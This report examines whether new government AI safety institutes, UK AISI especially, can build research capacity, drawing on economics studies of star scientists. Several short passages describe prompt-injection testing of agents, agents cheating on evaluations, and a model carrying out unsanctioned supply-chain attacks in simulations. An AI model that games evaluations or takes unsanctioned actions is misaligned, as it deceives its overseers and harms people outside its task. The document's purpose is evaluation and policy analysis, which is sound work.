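# Can newly founded government AI safety institutes build real research capacity?

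## What the institutes are, and what counts as research capacity

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches the risks they pose. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. By the end of 2024, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada and Kenya, among others, had them too. Their names vary, and some have changed. The British institute, UK AISI, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since taken a longer name that includes "super intelligence".

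The institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A few companies build these models and employ, or want to employ, most of the people who know how to test them. So it is unclear whether a new government institute can do original research or will end up running other people's tests.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

Much of what an outsider would need to know about a frontier model is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how self-assessment has gone in other industries. When developers give outsiders access, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

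Britain had a further reason. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) notes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. This puts them outside British jurisdiction, so the government cannot easily order them to explain themselves, but it can employ people to investigate. On 29 November 2026 UK AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing how uncertain they were (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In the transcript, posted as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credits Rishi Sunak, a predecessor from the rival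 party, with founding the institute.

None of this shows that the government has to do the testing itself. Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, for-profit and non-profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Their worry is reasonable, as the daily work of an institute's staff shows.

Most of the institutes' research is evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. One example is a test that CAISI's staff built for agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and files, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in something it reads. According to slides from NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the staff first built a replica of Google's office software from scratch, then used language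 models to fill it with thousands of realistic files and data points. In a test of this kind, the evaluators then write tasks, hide attacks among the files, set a rule for what counts as a successful attack, run each model many times, and count the successful attacks.

The count can mislead. A model that resists last year's attacks may fail against a slightly altered one, and CAISI's staff concluded that security benchmarks often overstate how well models hold up against attackers who adapt. They therefore built a second system that uses an evolutionary search (generate attacks, keep the ones that work best, vary them, repeat) and measures how much of this effort it takes to break each model. Agents also cheat on evaluations to score higher, a problem CAISI has published research on. Some questions, such as how much AI help improves a person's performance (called uplift), require studying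 people as well as models. In November 2026 the agency sought public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI).

At each of these steps, a less skilled tester gets a more reassuring result. A model looks less capable than it is if the tester doesn't know how to get the best out of it, and more secure than it is if the attacks are poor. The same skills are useful to companies that want their models to perform better or resist attack. NIST's slides end with questions for the agency's outside advisers, including how it can recruit talented AI researchers faster.

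### Size, money and legal powers

The table is current as of December 2026, and older figures are marked with their dates. Founding dates come from the governments' own announcements. A dash means there is no reliable official figure.

| Institute | Founded | Parent body | Staff | Money | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | over 100 technical, about 200 in all (June 2026) | an additional £120 million (October 2026) | none in statute; companies cooperate voluntarily |
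| CAISI (US) | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | – | – | none of its own; voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | early 2024 | European Commission | over 125 in all (2025) | – | can demand information and model access; the Commission can fine |
| Japan AISI | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – | none |
| Singapore AISI | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | – | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | none |
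| Canadian AISI | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | – | C$50 million over five years (2024) | none |
| Kenya AISI | in the international network since November 2024 | Government of Kenya | – | – | none |

The British staff figures come from a job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, in which the institute also calls its technical team the largest of its kind in any government. The funding figure comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is not an annual budget, because it adds to the money the institute already had. The institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the science department, but ministers reorganised Whitehall in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), and the Commons committee that reported on the institute in November now oversees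 a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

UK AISI is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models or halt a deployment. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Even after the directors' letter, Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

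CAISI is in much the same position. Its job, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre is also industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it has to assess foreign models and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Staff who do original research there also have a good deal of other work.

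The EU AI Office is the exception. The EU's AI Act lets it demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, and lets the Commission impose fines, under enforcement powers that began to apply in August 2026. So far there is little sign that these legal powers have made the office the strongest tester. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The EU AI Office is their example of "execution without design", an evaluator that runs tests others designed.

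In a 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of the Kenyan researchers running a model, but they worked from published documents and may have missed undocumented work. They add that this division of labour doesn't settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

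### Four tests of research capacity

Research capacity here means the lasting ability to answer new research questions independently. This ability is hard to observe directly, but four things would be good evidence of it.

**Others adopt the institute's methods.** UK AISI's clearest candidate is Inspect, its free evaluation software, which it says researchers around the world now use. Adoption counts as evidence because nobody has to use it. This test is also the easiest of the four to check from outside, since the code and many of the papers that rely on it are public. However, good software engineers could pass it without answering any new scientific questions.

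**The institute finds things the developers did not already have.** This criterion matters most and is the hardest to check, because companies keep their internal results secret and may already know about a finding that is new to the public. UK AISI says that its testing has "driven concrete safety improvements" at leading developers. That may well be true, but the claim comes from an advertisement for the job of leading the institute. Better evidence would be a developer saying publicly that it changed a specific safeguard because of an institute's finding, and that its own staff had missed the problem.

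**Results arrive in time for release decisions.** The evidence is the date the institute delivered its result and the date the company released the model. A study that arrives a month late may still be good science, but it can't have affected the release. Legal position matters a lot for this test, since an institute without a right of access works to the company's timetable. For some models, an evaluator can't pass the test at all. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, for instance, which the Chinese company Z.ai published with open weights (the model's parameters, free for anyone to download) on 16 June 2026. No one can take back an open-weight release, but the assessment can still help people decide whether to adopt the model.

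**The work continues after key people leave.** Adan and colleagues similarly argue that independent evaluation requires the continuity to keep assessing over time, as well as freedom of judgement and the practical ability to run and repeat tests. An institute can't show continuity until somebody important has left, and some departures test it more than others. UK AISI was recruiting a director in June 2026, but that post covers policy, national security and operations. Losing the Chief Research Officer, who leads on the science, or the handful of people who built the main evaluations would be a much better test.

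An institute might meet one of these criteria and fail the others. A small team that runs standard tests very quickly would meet the third and possibly none of the others. Academics on sabbatical might produce findings that surprise the developers, but then return to their universities.

Governments usually report inputs rather than research capacity itself: how many people they have hired, how much they are spending, and which well-known researchers have joined. A hundred technical staff could spend their time running tests that other people wrote. Spending can also build skills outside the institute. UK AISI has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams worldwide through its Alignment Project, which may be an excellent use of public funds, but the resulting skills belong largely to those teams. Well-known researchers built their records elsewhere, often with a company's computers and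 colleagues, and it is unclear whether they can do similar work without those resources.

Some evidence suggests that countries acquire the inputs first and the ability later, if at all. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and rated most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The review used only public information, so it may have undercounted work that governments keep quiet. It also rated whole countries, and an institute can be stronger than its country as a whole.

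Inputs such as staff and money are a poor guide to which institutes will succeed, because a government can provide them all in one budget and the institute may still not develop the ability to do research. Inputs are necessary, since an institute with no staff and no money will certainly fail all four tests. They are also most of what can be observed in an institute that is only two or three years old.

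### Comparing changes in two groups

Economists have extensively studied whether hiring a star scientist, a researcher whose output or reputation is far above most of the field, improves an institution's work. Most of their data come from universities, and most of their studies use a design called difference-in-differences.

The idea is simple. Take a department that published 10 papers a year before it hired a star and 16 a year afterwards. The rise is 6, but it would be a mistake to credit the star with all of it, because the whole field may have been growing. So the economist finds similar departments that hired no star over the same years. Say they went from 10 papers to 13. They rose by 3 without any star, and the estimate of the star's effect is the difference between the two changes:

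(16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3 papers a year.

The two groups don't need to start at the same level. If the comparison departments had gone from 20 papers to 23, the answer would still be 3, because the calculation uses only the changes. Differences between departments that stay fixed over the period, such as a better library or a richer university, don't affect the result.

The method does assume that, without the star, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe it directly, since the department did hire the star, so economists usually check whether the two groups were moving together in the years before the event. If the department was already pulling ahead, the star may have joined because it was improving, and the estimate is too high. This is a serious worry with hiring, since stars choose where they go. It's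 less of a worry with sudden deaths, because their timing seldom has anything to do with how the colleagues' work was going, so economists have made heavy use of them.

A second difficulty is that the star may have come from one of the comparison departments. Losing the star may have lowered that department's output, in which case the gap between the two groups overstates what the star added to the new department.

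This method is of little use for studying AI safety institutes themselves. The network has about ten, governments set up most of them within about a year of one another, and the models they study have changed greatly since, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The estimates therefore come from university departments and other laboratories, and how well they apply to a government office that tests other people's products is partly a matter of judgement.

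## How the first senior hires affect who applies next

A new institute has no track record, so good researchers must judge it mainly by who already works there. The first senior hires may therefore affect who applies next, as well as contributing their own research. The most detailed evidence on this comes from biology. In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) studied 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada, using a difference-in-differences method and 149,947 articles from 1980 to 2008.

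They included an article only if one of the field's four society journals had cited it, and gave more weight to articles that received more of those citations in their first five years. They tracked scientists' moves between universities through the addresses on their papers. A scientist counted as a star if his or her accumulated weighted output was in the top tenth of the field at the time of the move. Stars produced about six times as much a year as everyone else. Over the period, 106 of the departments hired at least one star. The comparison group consisted of the 34 that never did and departments that had not yet hired their first.

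Agrawal and colleagues found that a department's output per scientist rose by 46% after a star arrived, even excluding the papers that the star wrote without local colleagues. The increase came mainly from people hired after the star, as the mean quality of new hires rose by 64%. Quality here means what they had published before arriving, so the new department can't have contributed to it. Most of these hires were not the star's students, and the median one had been publishing elsewhere for almost ten years. Scientists already in the department produced no more than before on average, although the few who worked on the star's own topics did produce more.

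Hiring a first star had a much stronger effect outside the 25 top-ranked departments, where output rose by about three quarters. Inside the top 25, output hardly changed. The quality of new hires rose in both groups, but far more in the lower-ranked one. This is encouraging for AI safety institutes, since none of them started near the top of its field.

### The recruitment function

Agrawal and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. They split a department's scientists into those who work in the star's field (field 1) and those who work in another (field 2), and they write down how good an applicant the department can get for each vacancy in field 1. In slightly simplified notation, this recruitment function is

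q_j = a(1 + s)A1 + bA2 − cj

Here q_j is the quality of the jth-best applicant. A1 is the combined publication record of the department's existing scientists in field 1, and A2 is the same for field 2. The star's own record divided by A1 is s, so hiring the star adds sA1 to the department's combined record. a and b measure how strongly existing colleagues in each field attract new ones. In the model, a is larger than b, on the assumption that people care most about colleagues in their own field. c measures how fast quality drops as the department works down its list of applicants.

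Suppose that a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 1 and A2 = 4, and look at the first recruit (j = 1). These numbers are invented for illustration. A small department has A1 = 10 and hires a star who adds 5 units, so s = 0.5:

Without the star: 10 + 2 − 1 = 11

With the star: 15 + 2 − 1 = 16

If a large department with A1 = 100 hires the same star, s is only 0.05 and the department's first recruit goes from 101 to 106. Both departments gain 5 units, which is a 45% improvement for the small one and 5% for the large one.

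In the same example, the small department with its star attracts a first recruit of quality 16, while the large department without a star attracts one of quality 101. For an institute that starts from almost nothing (A1 = 0), hiring this star would raise the quality of the first recruit from 1 to 6, which is still lower than the small department gets without a star. An AI company corresponds to the large department, so one famous hire is unlikely to close much of the gap. The function also leaves out pay and a sense of public purpose, both of which probably matter more in a choice between a government and a company than in one between two universities.

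How much a star improves later hiring depends on how many posts are open. If the small department has five posts to fill in field 1, its recruits have qualities 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 without the star and 16, 15, 14, 13 and 12 with the star, so total quality rises from 45 to 70. If it has one post, the total rises from 11 to 16. If it has none, it has to turn away the excellent applicants the star attracts. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that organisations with room to hire more people benefit more from a star.

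They also assume that the number of posts is fixed, so when a star tilts hiring towards his or her own field, each extra post there means one fewer in the other field. This could be a real problem for an institute that has to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion and loss of control at once.

### Did the stars cause the improvement?

Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about crediting stars with the better hiring that follows their arrival, partly because stars may choose departments that are already improving. A department might also use a large donation or a new building to attract a star and better junior people at the same time, in which case the star would seem to have caused hiring that the new resources made possible.

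Output and the quality of the people joining were flat in the years before the star came, which counts against the idea that stars were joining departments already on the way up. The researchers also looked at developmental biology in the same universities, reasoning that a richer university would improve there too, and found no change. Controlling for grants from the US National Science Foundation made little difference. These checks are good, but none of them would detect a sudden private gift earmarked for evolutionary biology.

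The sizes of these effects are also less certain than their direction. When Agrawal and colleagues let each department follow its own long-run trend, the gain in output per scientist shrank from 46% to about 22%, while the estimated gain in joiner quality grew. Some stars may also have negotiated posts for people they already wanted to bring, which would raise joiner quality even if the star's reputation attracted no one. Departments hired 2.8% more people in the three years after the star arrived than in the three years before, so this may have happened, though not on a large scale.

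If a star mostly helps a department recruit better people, that department's gain may be another's loss. Agrawal and colleagues see no clear case for a central planner to move stars around. But a government setting up a testing institute may want skilled evaluators to work for the public even if their total number stays the same. This reason for hiring them is weaker if they come from non-profit groups that were already testing models independently.

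### Evidence from dismissed scientists

The worry that stars choose rising departments doesn't arise when a government removes them for reasons unrelated to their work. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university professors, under a law passed in April 1933. Some departments lost more than half their scientists and others lost none. He compared these losses with the damage from Allied bombing, which was so inaccurate that it destroyed some science buildings and missed others more or less by chance.

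Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments differ from one another), compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Waldinger's 2012 working version of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* reports that bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while departments that had lost people were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the losses. Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered output several times as much as losing an average one.

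The departments' output was still below normal in 1980, although nearly everyone who worked in them in 1933 had retired by then. Weaker hiring explains this better than department size or the productivity of the surviving colleagues. For each scientist dismissed, the quality of a department's later recruits fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, and it was still lower in 1980. The fall was larger when the department had lost its best people. Waldinger also considers department size, but the departments, though smaller for decades, were back to normal size by 1980. The surviving colleagues hadn't become less productive.

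The University of Göttingen is the famous example of one senior hire leading to another. The mathematician David Hilbert helped recruit the physicist Max Born, who then helped recruit the physicist James Franck. Both Born and Franck won Nobel Prizes. The government dismissed them in 1933, and by 1940 Göttingen had lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians and 8 of its 20 physicists, including people who would have attracted and helped choose the next generation.

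This fits well with the biology study, and its cause is clearer. But it is evidence about losing stars, and hiring one may not have an equal and opposite effect. Part of the effect was also specific to universities, because the affected departments trained weaker doctoral students and German universities often hired their own graduates. An AI safety institute doesn't award doctorates. Waldinger adds that the result doesn't make equipment unimportant, since Germany rebuilt the bombed departments and some sciences now depend much more on expensive machines. AI research is one of them, so a star without computers would probably attract fewer people today than Hilbert did.

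### Whom UK AISI hired, and in what order

UK AISI is a useful test because it published an account of its own early hiring. It began in mid-2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who wrote regular progress reports. According to the first, from September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join.

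Eleven weeks later, Hogarth had recruited Yarin Gal as research director, who kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge to help plan the research. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models. The less senior researchers came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations that specialise in AI safety.

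At the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) announced the appointments of Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced two more research directors in *AI Safety Institute*: the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield and Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving is best known for debate, a proposal for having AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge difficult questions. The same report said that Krueger was returning to academic work and that Chowdhury would collaborate in other ways.

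| Date | Combined years of frontier AI experience | Technical researchers | Senior arrivals announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | – |
| September 2023 | over 50 | – | Gal, Krueger |
| October 2023 | 150 | – | Leung, Chowdhury |
| February 2024 | 168 | 23 | Irving, Summerfield |
| May 2024 | – | over 30 | – |
| June 2026 | – | over 100 | – |

The May 2024 figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, which also announced that Leung had become Chief Technology Officer. Hogarth's main measure of success was combined years of experience, which is crude because ten people with two years each count the same as one person with twenty. The total rose from 3 to 150 before anyone outside knew that Irving was joining.

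Similarly, headcount shows no sign that hiring sped up after Irving's appointment. The institute added nearly three technical researchers a month from June 2023 to February 2024, at least two a month from February to May 2024, and nearly three a month from May 2024 to June 2026. These net figures are rough because two of the counts are only minimums, but they suggest nearly steady growth.

This doesn't refute the recruitment effect. In the biology study, too, the star changed the quality of recruits but barely changed their number. The number of posts at UK AISI presumably depended on its budget. The proper test would compare the earlier publications of people who joined just before February 2024 with those of people who joined just after, though it would still lack a comparison group.

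### Was it the star, the money or the mission?

In its second report, the Taskforce called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge and wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The same passage also lists the prestige of AI companies and the chance to learn there as obstacles. The companies benefit from the same effect of senior hires on recruitment, since strong researchers already work there and attract others.

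Hogarth clearly believed that well-known hires attract applicants. In his February 2024 report he named Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal and told any reader who would love to work with them to apply. He also recalled a potential recruit saying in July 2023 that the Taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". The story is good evidence that at least one candidate judged the organisation by the well-known researchers it could attract, but it is weak evidence of how many people applied because of Irving, and it comes from a recruitment pitch.

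Irving's own reasons were more about the mission. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he thought that progress on AI safety was too slow, that governments could help companies coordinate, and that he would have more impact at the institute than on a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. The post isn't neutral, since it appeared on the institute's website and ends by inviting applications, but it gives no sign that a particular colleague drew him in.

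Irving was attracted partly because so few people, especially senior ones, did technical work close to policy. This conflicts with the model's recruitment function, in which a shortage of strong colleagues puts applicants off. For someone who wants to make the largest difference, that shortage can be a reason to come. If many early recruits thought this way, the institute had an initial advantage that will shrink as it fills up, and it will have to rely more on the quality of its staff to attract applicants.

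*Reflections on AISI*, which Irving published on his own site, naml.us, in 2026, shows some sign of this shift. He wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and tried to recruit a successor. By then his pitch included a "deep bench" of talented people as well as influence over policy. He also admitted that when he left Google DeepMind, he had thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise policymakers, and that he had been wrong about how much research an independent body could do. So the institute's most prominent scientist joined to advise policymakers, not because it was already a great place to do research.

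The order of events also raises the first caveat from the biology study, because Irving seems to have been a star choosing a rising organisation. He accepted in December 2023, after the Taskforce had built a team, persuaded companies to promise access to their models and held a global summit with the Prime Minister's support. Hogarth presented the appointment as a result of what the Taskforce had built. Irving's arrival may still have brought in better people, but the momentum and political support came first and would have attracted some of them anyway.

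Leung's case suggests another way a senior hire can matter. Her field was governance, so a measure based on machine learning citations might not count her as a star. Yet the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research capability. An early leader who designs good interviews, picks people well and gets them what they need could raise the quality of recruits without attracting more applicants. The biology data can't distinguish this effect from that of reputation, because both would lead to better recruits.

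The institute's research does seem to have shifted towards Irving's field. Soon after he started in April 2024, the institute set up a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and later split it into several teams. Irving's work moved towards alignment. But a research director can simply decide to create teams in his area, so this doesn't prove that his name attracted applicants.

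### Stars need posts to fill

Hogarth had 23 technical researchers when he announced Irving's appointment in February 2024, and he wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Irving's reputation could therefore help fill around 30 posts. In the recruitment function, the total gain from a star hire grows with the number of posts to fill, so the timing was close to ideal, however much of the later hiring the appointment explains.

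In late 2026 the AI Security Institute again needs senior scientists, because Irving and Gal have left and Leung has moved to a part-time role. In October its job board showed eight listings. Four were definite vacancies, and the other four, including the one for a research director, were only invitations to express interest. The extra £120 million that the Treasury announced that month may well pay for more posts. If it does, the institute should appoint a new research director before filling them, because a director who arrives afterwards can only influence the hiring that is left.

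## What colleagues add to each other's work, and what a departure costs

A senior scientist can also improve the work of people who are already there. Economists call one researcher's effect on another's output a peer effect. It can come from joint projects, where each person does what the other can't, or from ideas, which may help others in the same field wherever they work. People who share a building may also help each other through everyday conversation, even if they study different things. If a chief scientist moves abroad, the institute can probably continue the joint projects and can certainly still read the papers, but it loses the conversations. How much the departure hurts the institute therefore depends on which of these matters most.

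### What co-authors lose when a star dies

Good researchers tend to choose each other as collaborators, so a star's co-authors may publish a lot simply because they are good themselves. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths. Of 10,349 leading life scientists, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. The researchers used obituaries to exclude the 136 whose deaths colleagues could have expected, leaving 112.

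The researchers used a yearly census of medical school staff to identify 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author, about 47 for each star. They then used difference-in-differences to compare these co-authors with similar scientists whose own star collaborator was still alive. They were concerned that collaborations naturally become more productive for a while and then fade, so a co-author's output might have fallen even if the star had lived.

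After the star's death, the co-authors' output, weighted by publication quality, fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. The loss is modest for each person, but over 47 people it adds up to roughly the whole output of two to four of them. Co-authors often work at other universities, so the star's employer would bear only part of the loss.

Azoulay and colleagues then tried to identify what the co-authors had lost. If the star had mainly supplied skills to joint projects, close and recent collaborators should have suffered most. They did suffer slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If the star had mainly supplied influence, the loss should have been greater for former trainees, or for co-authors of stars with good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder, but it wasn't. The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on topics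 similar to the star's, and for co-authors of heavily cited stars. Working on similar topics mattered more than working nearby, and the economists conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

The census leaves out the NIH's Bethesda campus, which is probably the closest thing in American biology to a government research institute. It also covers only faculty, so the study provides little evidence about what students and junior researchers lose.

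Losing an ordinary colleague can hurt too. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American tax and patent records to study inventors who died young. Eight years after a death, the inventor's former collaborators were earning about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down about 15%. The loss came from close-knit teams, and disruption at the firm wasn't the main cause. The economists attribute the loss to "team-specific capital", the value that particular people build up by working together, which an equally able replacement wouldn't bring.

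A researcher's output also doesn't fully predict how much their departure will hurt colleagues' work. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), the economist Alexander Oettl measured how helpful immunologists were by how often other scientists thanked them in papers. The quality of co-authors' work fell after very helpful scientists died, but did not change after the deaths of productive scientists who were unhelpful.

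### Why departmental colleagues lost nothing

Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science*, also from 2012, seems to contradict all this. He again used the Nazi government's dismissals, this time to follow the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. Scientists whose departments had lost colleagues, even very eminent ones, did no worse afterwards than those whose departments had lost nobody. The same was true when he looked only at losses of colleagues in the same specialty, such as theoretical physics.

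Both results can be true because the two studies looked at different relationships. Azoulay and colleagues followed people who had written papers with the star, wherever they worked. Waldinger followed people in the same department, most of whom had probably never written anything with the person who left. An earlier version of his study also covered co-authors, and found that the remaining scientists' output fell by about an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry.

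If ideas simply spread through a field, the theoretical physicists who stayed should have become less productive when other theoretical physicists in their department left. Perhaps "theoretical physics" is too broad a category, and the people in it were working on unrelated problems. Or perhaps ideas pass mainly between people who have worked together. The second explanation fits *Superstar Extinction* equally well, because everyone in that study had written with the star. But Agrawal and colleagues found that biologists who worked on an arriving star's topics produced more, and not all of them were the star's co-authors.

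The co-author results are probably more relevant to an AI safety institute. AI papers often have many authors, and a small institute's evaluations may involve people from several teams, so a departing scientist will have worked with a larger share of their colleagues than a physicist in a German department of the 1930s had.

### Who moves in after a star has gone

A star scientist can also keep others out of a subfield. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to subfields of biomedicine after 452 eminent scientists died. They defined each subfield with an algorithm that finds papers on similar topics, so it could include scientists who had never met the star. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose stars were still alive.

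Papers by the star's collaborators became less frequent, consistent with the earlier study, but papers by everyone else increased markedly. The economists were surprised that the new authors were mostly outsiders from other fields rather than the star's old rivals. These outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

These people seem to have stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, not because stars controlled grants or journals. But after a star died, the star's collaborators could still limit entry, especially if they influenced funding or publication.

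This complicates the case for famous hires, since a star who attracts good people to an institute might also discourage those with a different approach. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as high-energy physics, with its very large teams and expensive equipment. Research on frontier models shares some of these features.

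### Irving's departure from UK AISI

In spring 2026 Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's Chief Scientist, announced on naml.us that he was leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and would continue to advise the institute.

The non-profit launched on 10 June under the name Sequent, according to Jacob Pfau's list of forum posts, and later became Resolution. Two of its founders, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from UK AISI's alignment team. Holness-Tofts had run strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme for outside researchers, according to his profile at a training programme for AI safety researchers (MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*). Four more founders came from Timaeus, a small organisation that uses mathematics to study how neural networks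 learn. The founders wrote in the launch post that more researchers from UK AISI's alignment team were joining, but didn't name them or say how many.

In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026)). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant is worth about as much as the extra £120 million the Treasury announced for the whole of UK AISI in October, but Resolution plans to have only 40 to 80 staff within two years, far fewer than UK AISI. Resolution first spoke to the funder only six weeks before the grant was confirmed.

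UK AISI has since appointed new leaders, but they aren't replacements for Irving. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology entrepreneur, became director in August, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, gives the institute some continuity. He had been deputy director of its research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams (*Nate Burnikell*, his official biography). His earlier career was in government, not in AI research.

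It's less clear who now does Irving's scientific job. The institute's June advertisement for a director mentioned a Chief Research Officer who leads on the science, so somebody may have taken over part of his job. In November the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, described Irving as "Former Chief Scientist" and named no successor.

The alignment team still exists. UK AISI said in a 2025 job advertisement that Irving led its research, so the team must have lost a good deal of its direction when he and Pfau left. In August 2026 the Alignment Project's website still listed the team's support among what it offered grant-holders. In October AISI's *Current openings* listed one vacancy in the team, for someone to lead work on "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations". This sounds more applied than the theory Irving left to work on, but one job title is weak evidence.

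Some of the institute's alignment work was always done outside that team. The Red Team, whose staff attack models and safeguards to find their weaknesses, has its own group that looks for misalignment in frontier models, according to *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. The Red Team has kept publishing, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often in simulations than the company's earlier models did, according to the institute's blog.

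### What the studies predict for UK AISI

If Irving had died, the studies would predict a small, lasting fall in the output of his co-authors at UK AISI and almost no change for people who only worked near him. The actual effect of his departure is probably smaller, because he can still write papers with his old colleagues and answer their questions, and Resolution plans to publish openly by default. The physicists dismissed in 1933 were also still alive, but many had to emigrate, and continuing a joint project from abroad was much harder then.

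Oettl's result suggests the opposite. When Irving started, he spent about 80% of his time as a technical adviser on safety cases. By the end, he spent about 80% of his time advising most of the institute's research teams and 20% on alignment. Someone in that role helps many people who never write a paper with him, so studies of co-authors would not capture most of the loss when he leaves. A few hours a month as an outside adviser probably won't make up for it.

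The larger difference is that a star who moves, unlike one who dies, can take colleagues along. In a hypothetical team, the leader produces 3 units of research a year and ten members produce 1 unit each, for a total of 13. If the leader dies, the team loses those 3 units. If all ten members were co-authors, they also lose 5 to 8% of their own output, or 0.5 to 0.8 units, which leaves the team with a little over 9. If the leader instead sets up a new organisation and three members follow, the team is left with 7, even if the departure doesn't affect those who stay.

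A study designed like *Superstar Extinction* wouldn't pick up this extra loss, because it tracks researchers' output, not their employers'. It would count Pfau's papers as the work of one of Irving's co-authors whether Pfau wrote them in London or at Resolution. The 5 to 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an institute loses when a star leaves with part of the team.

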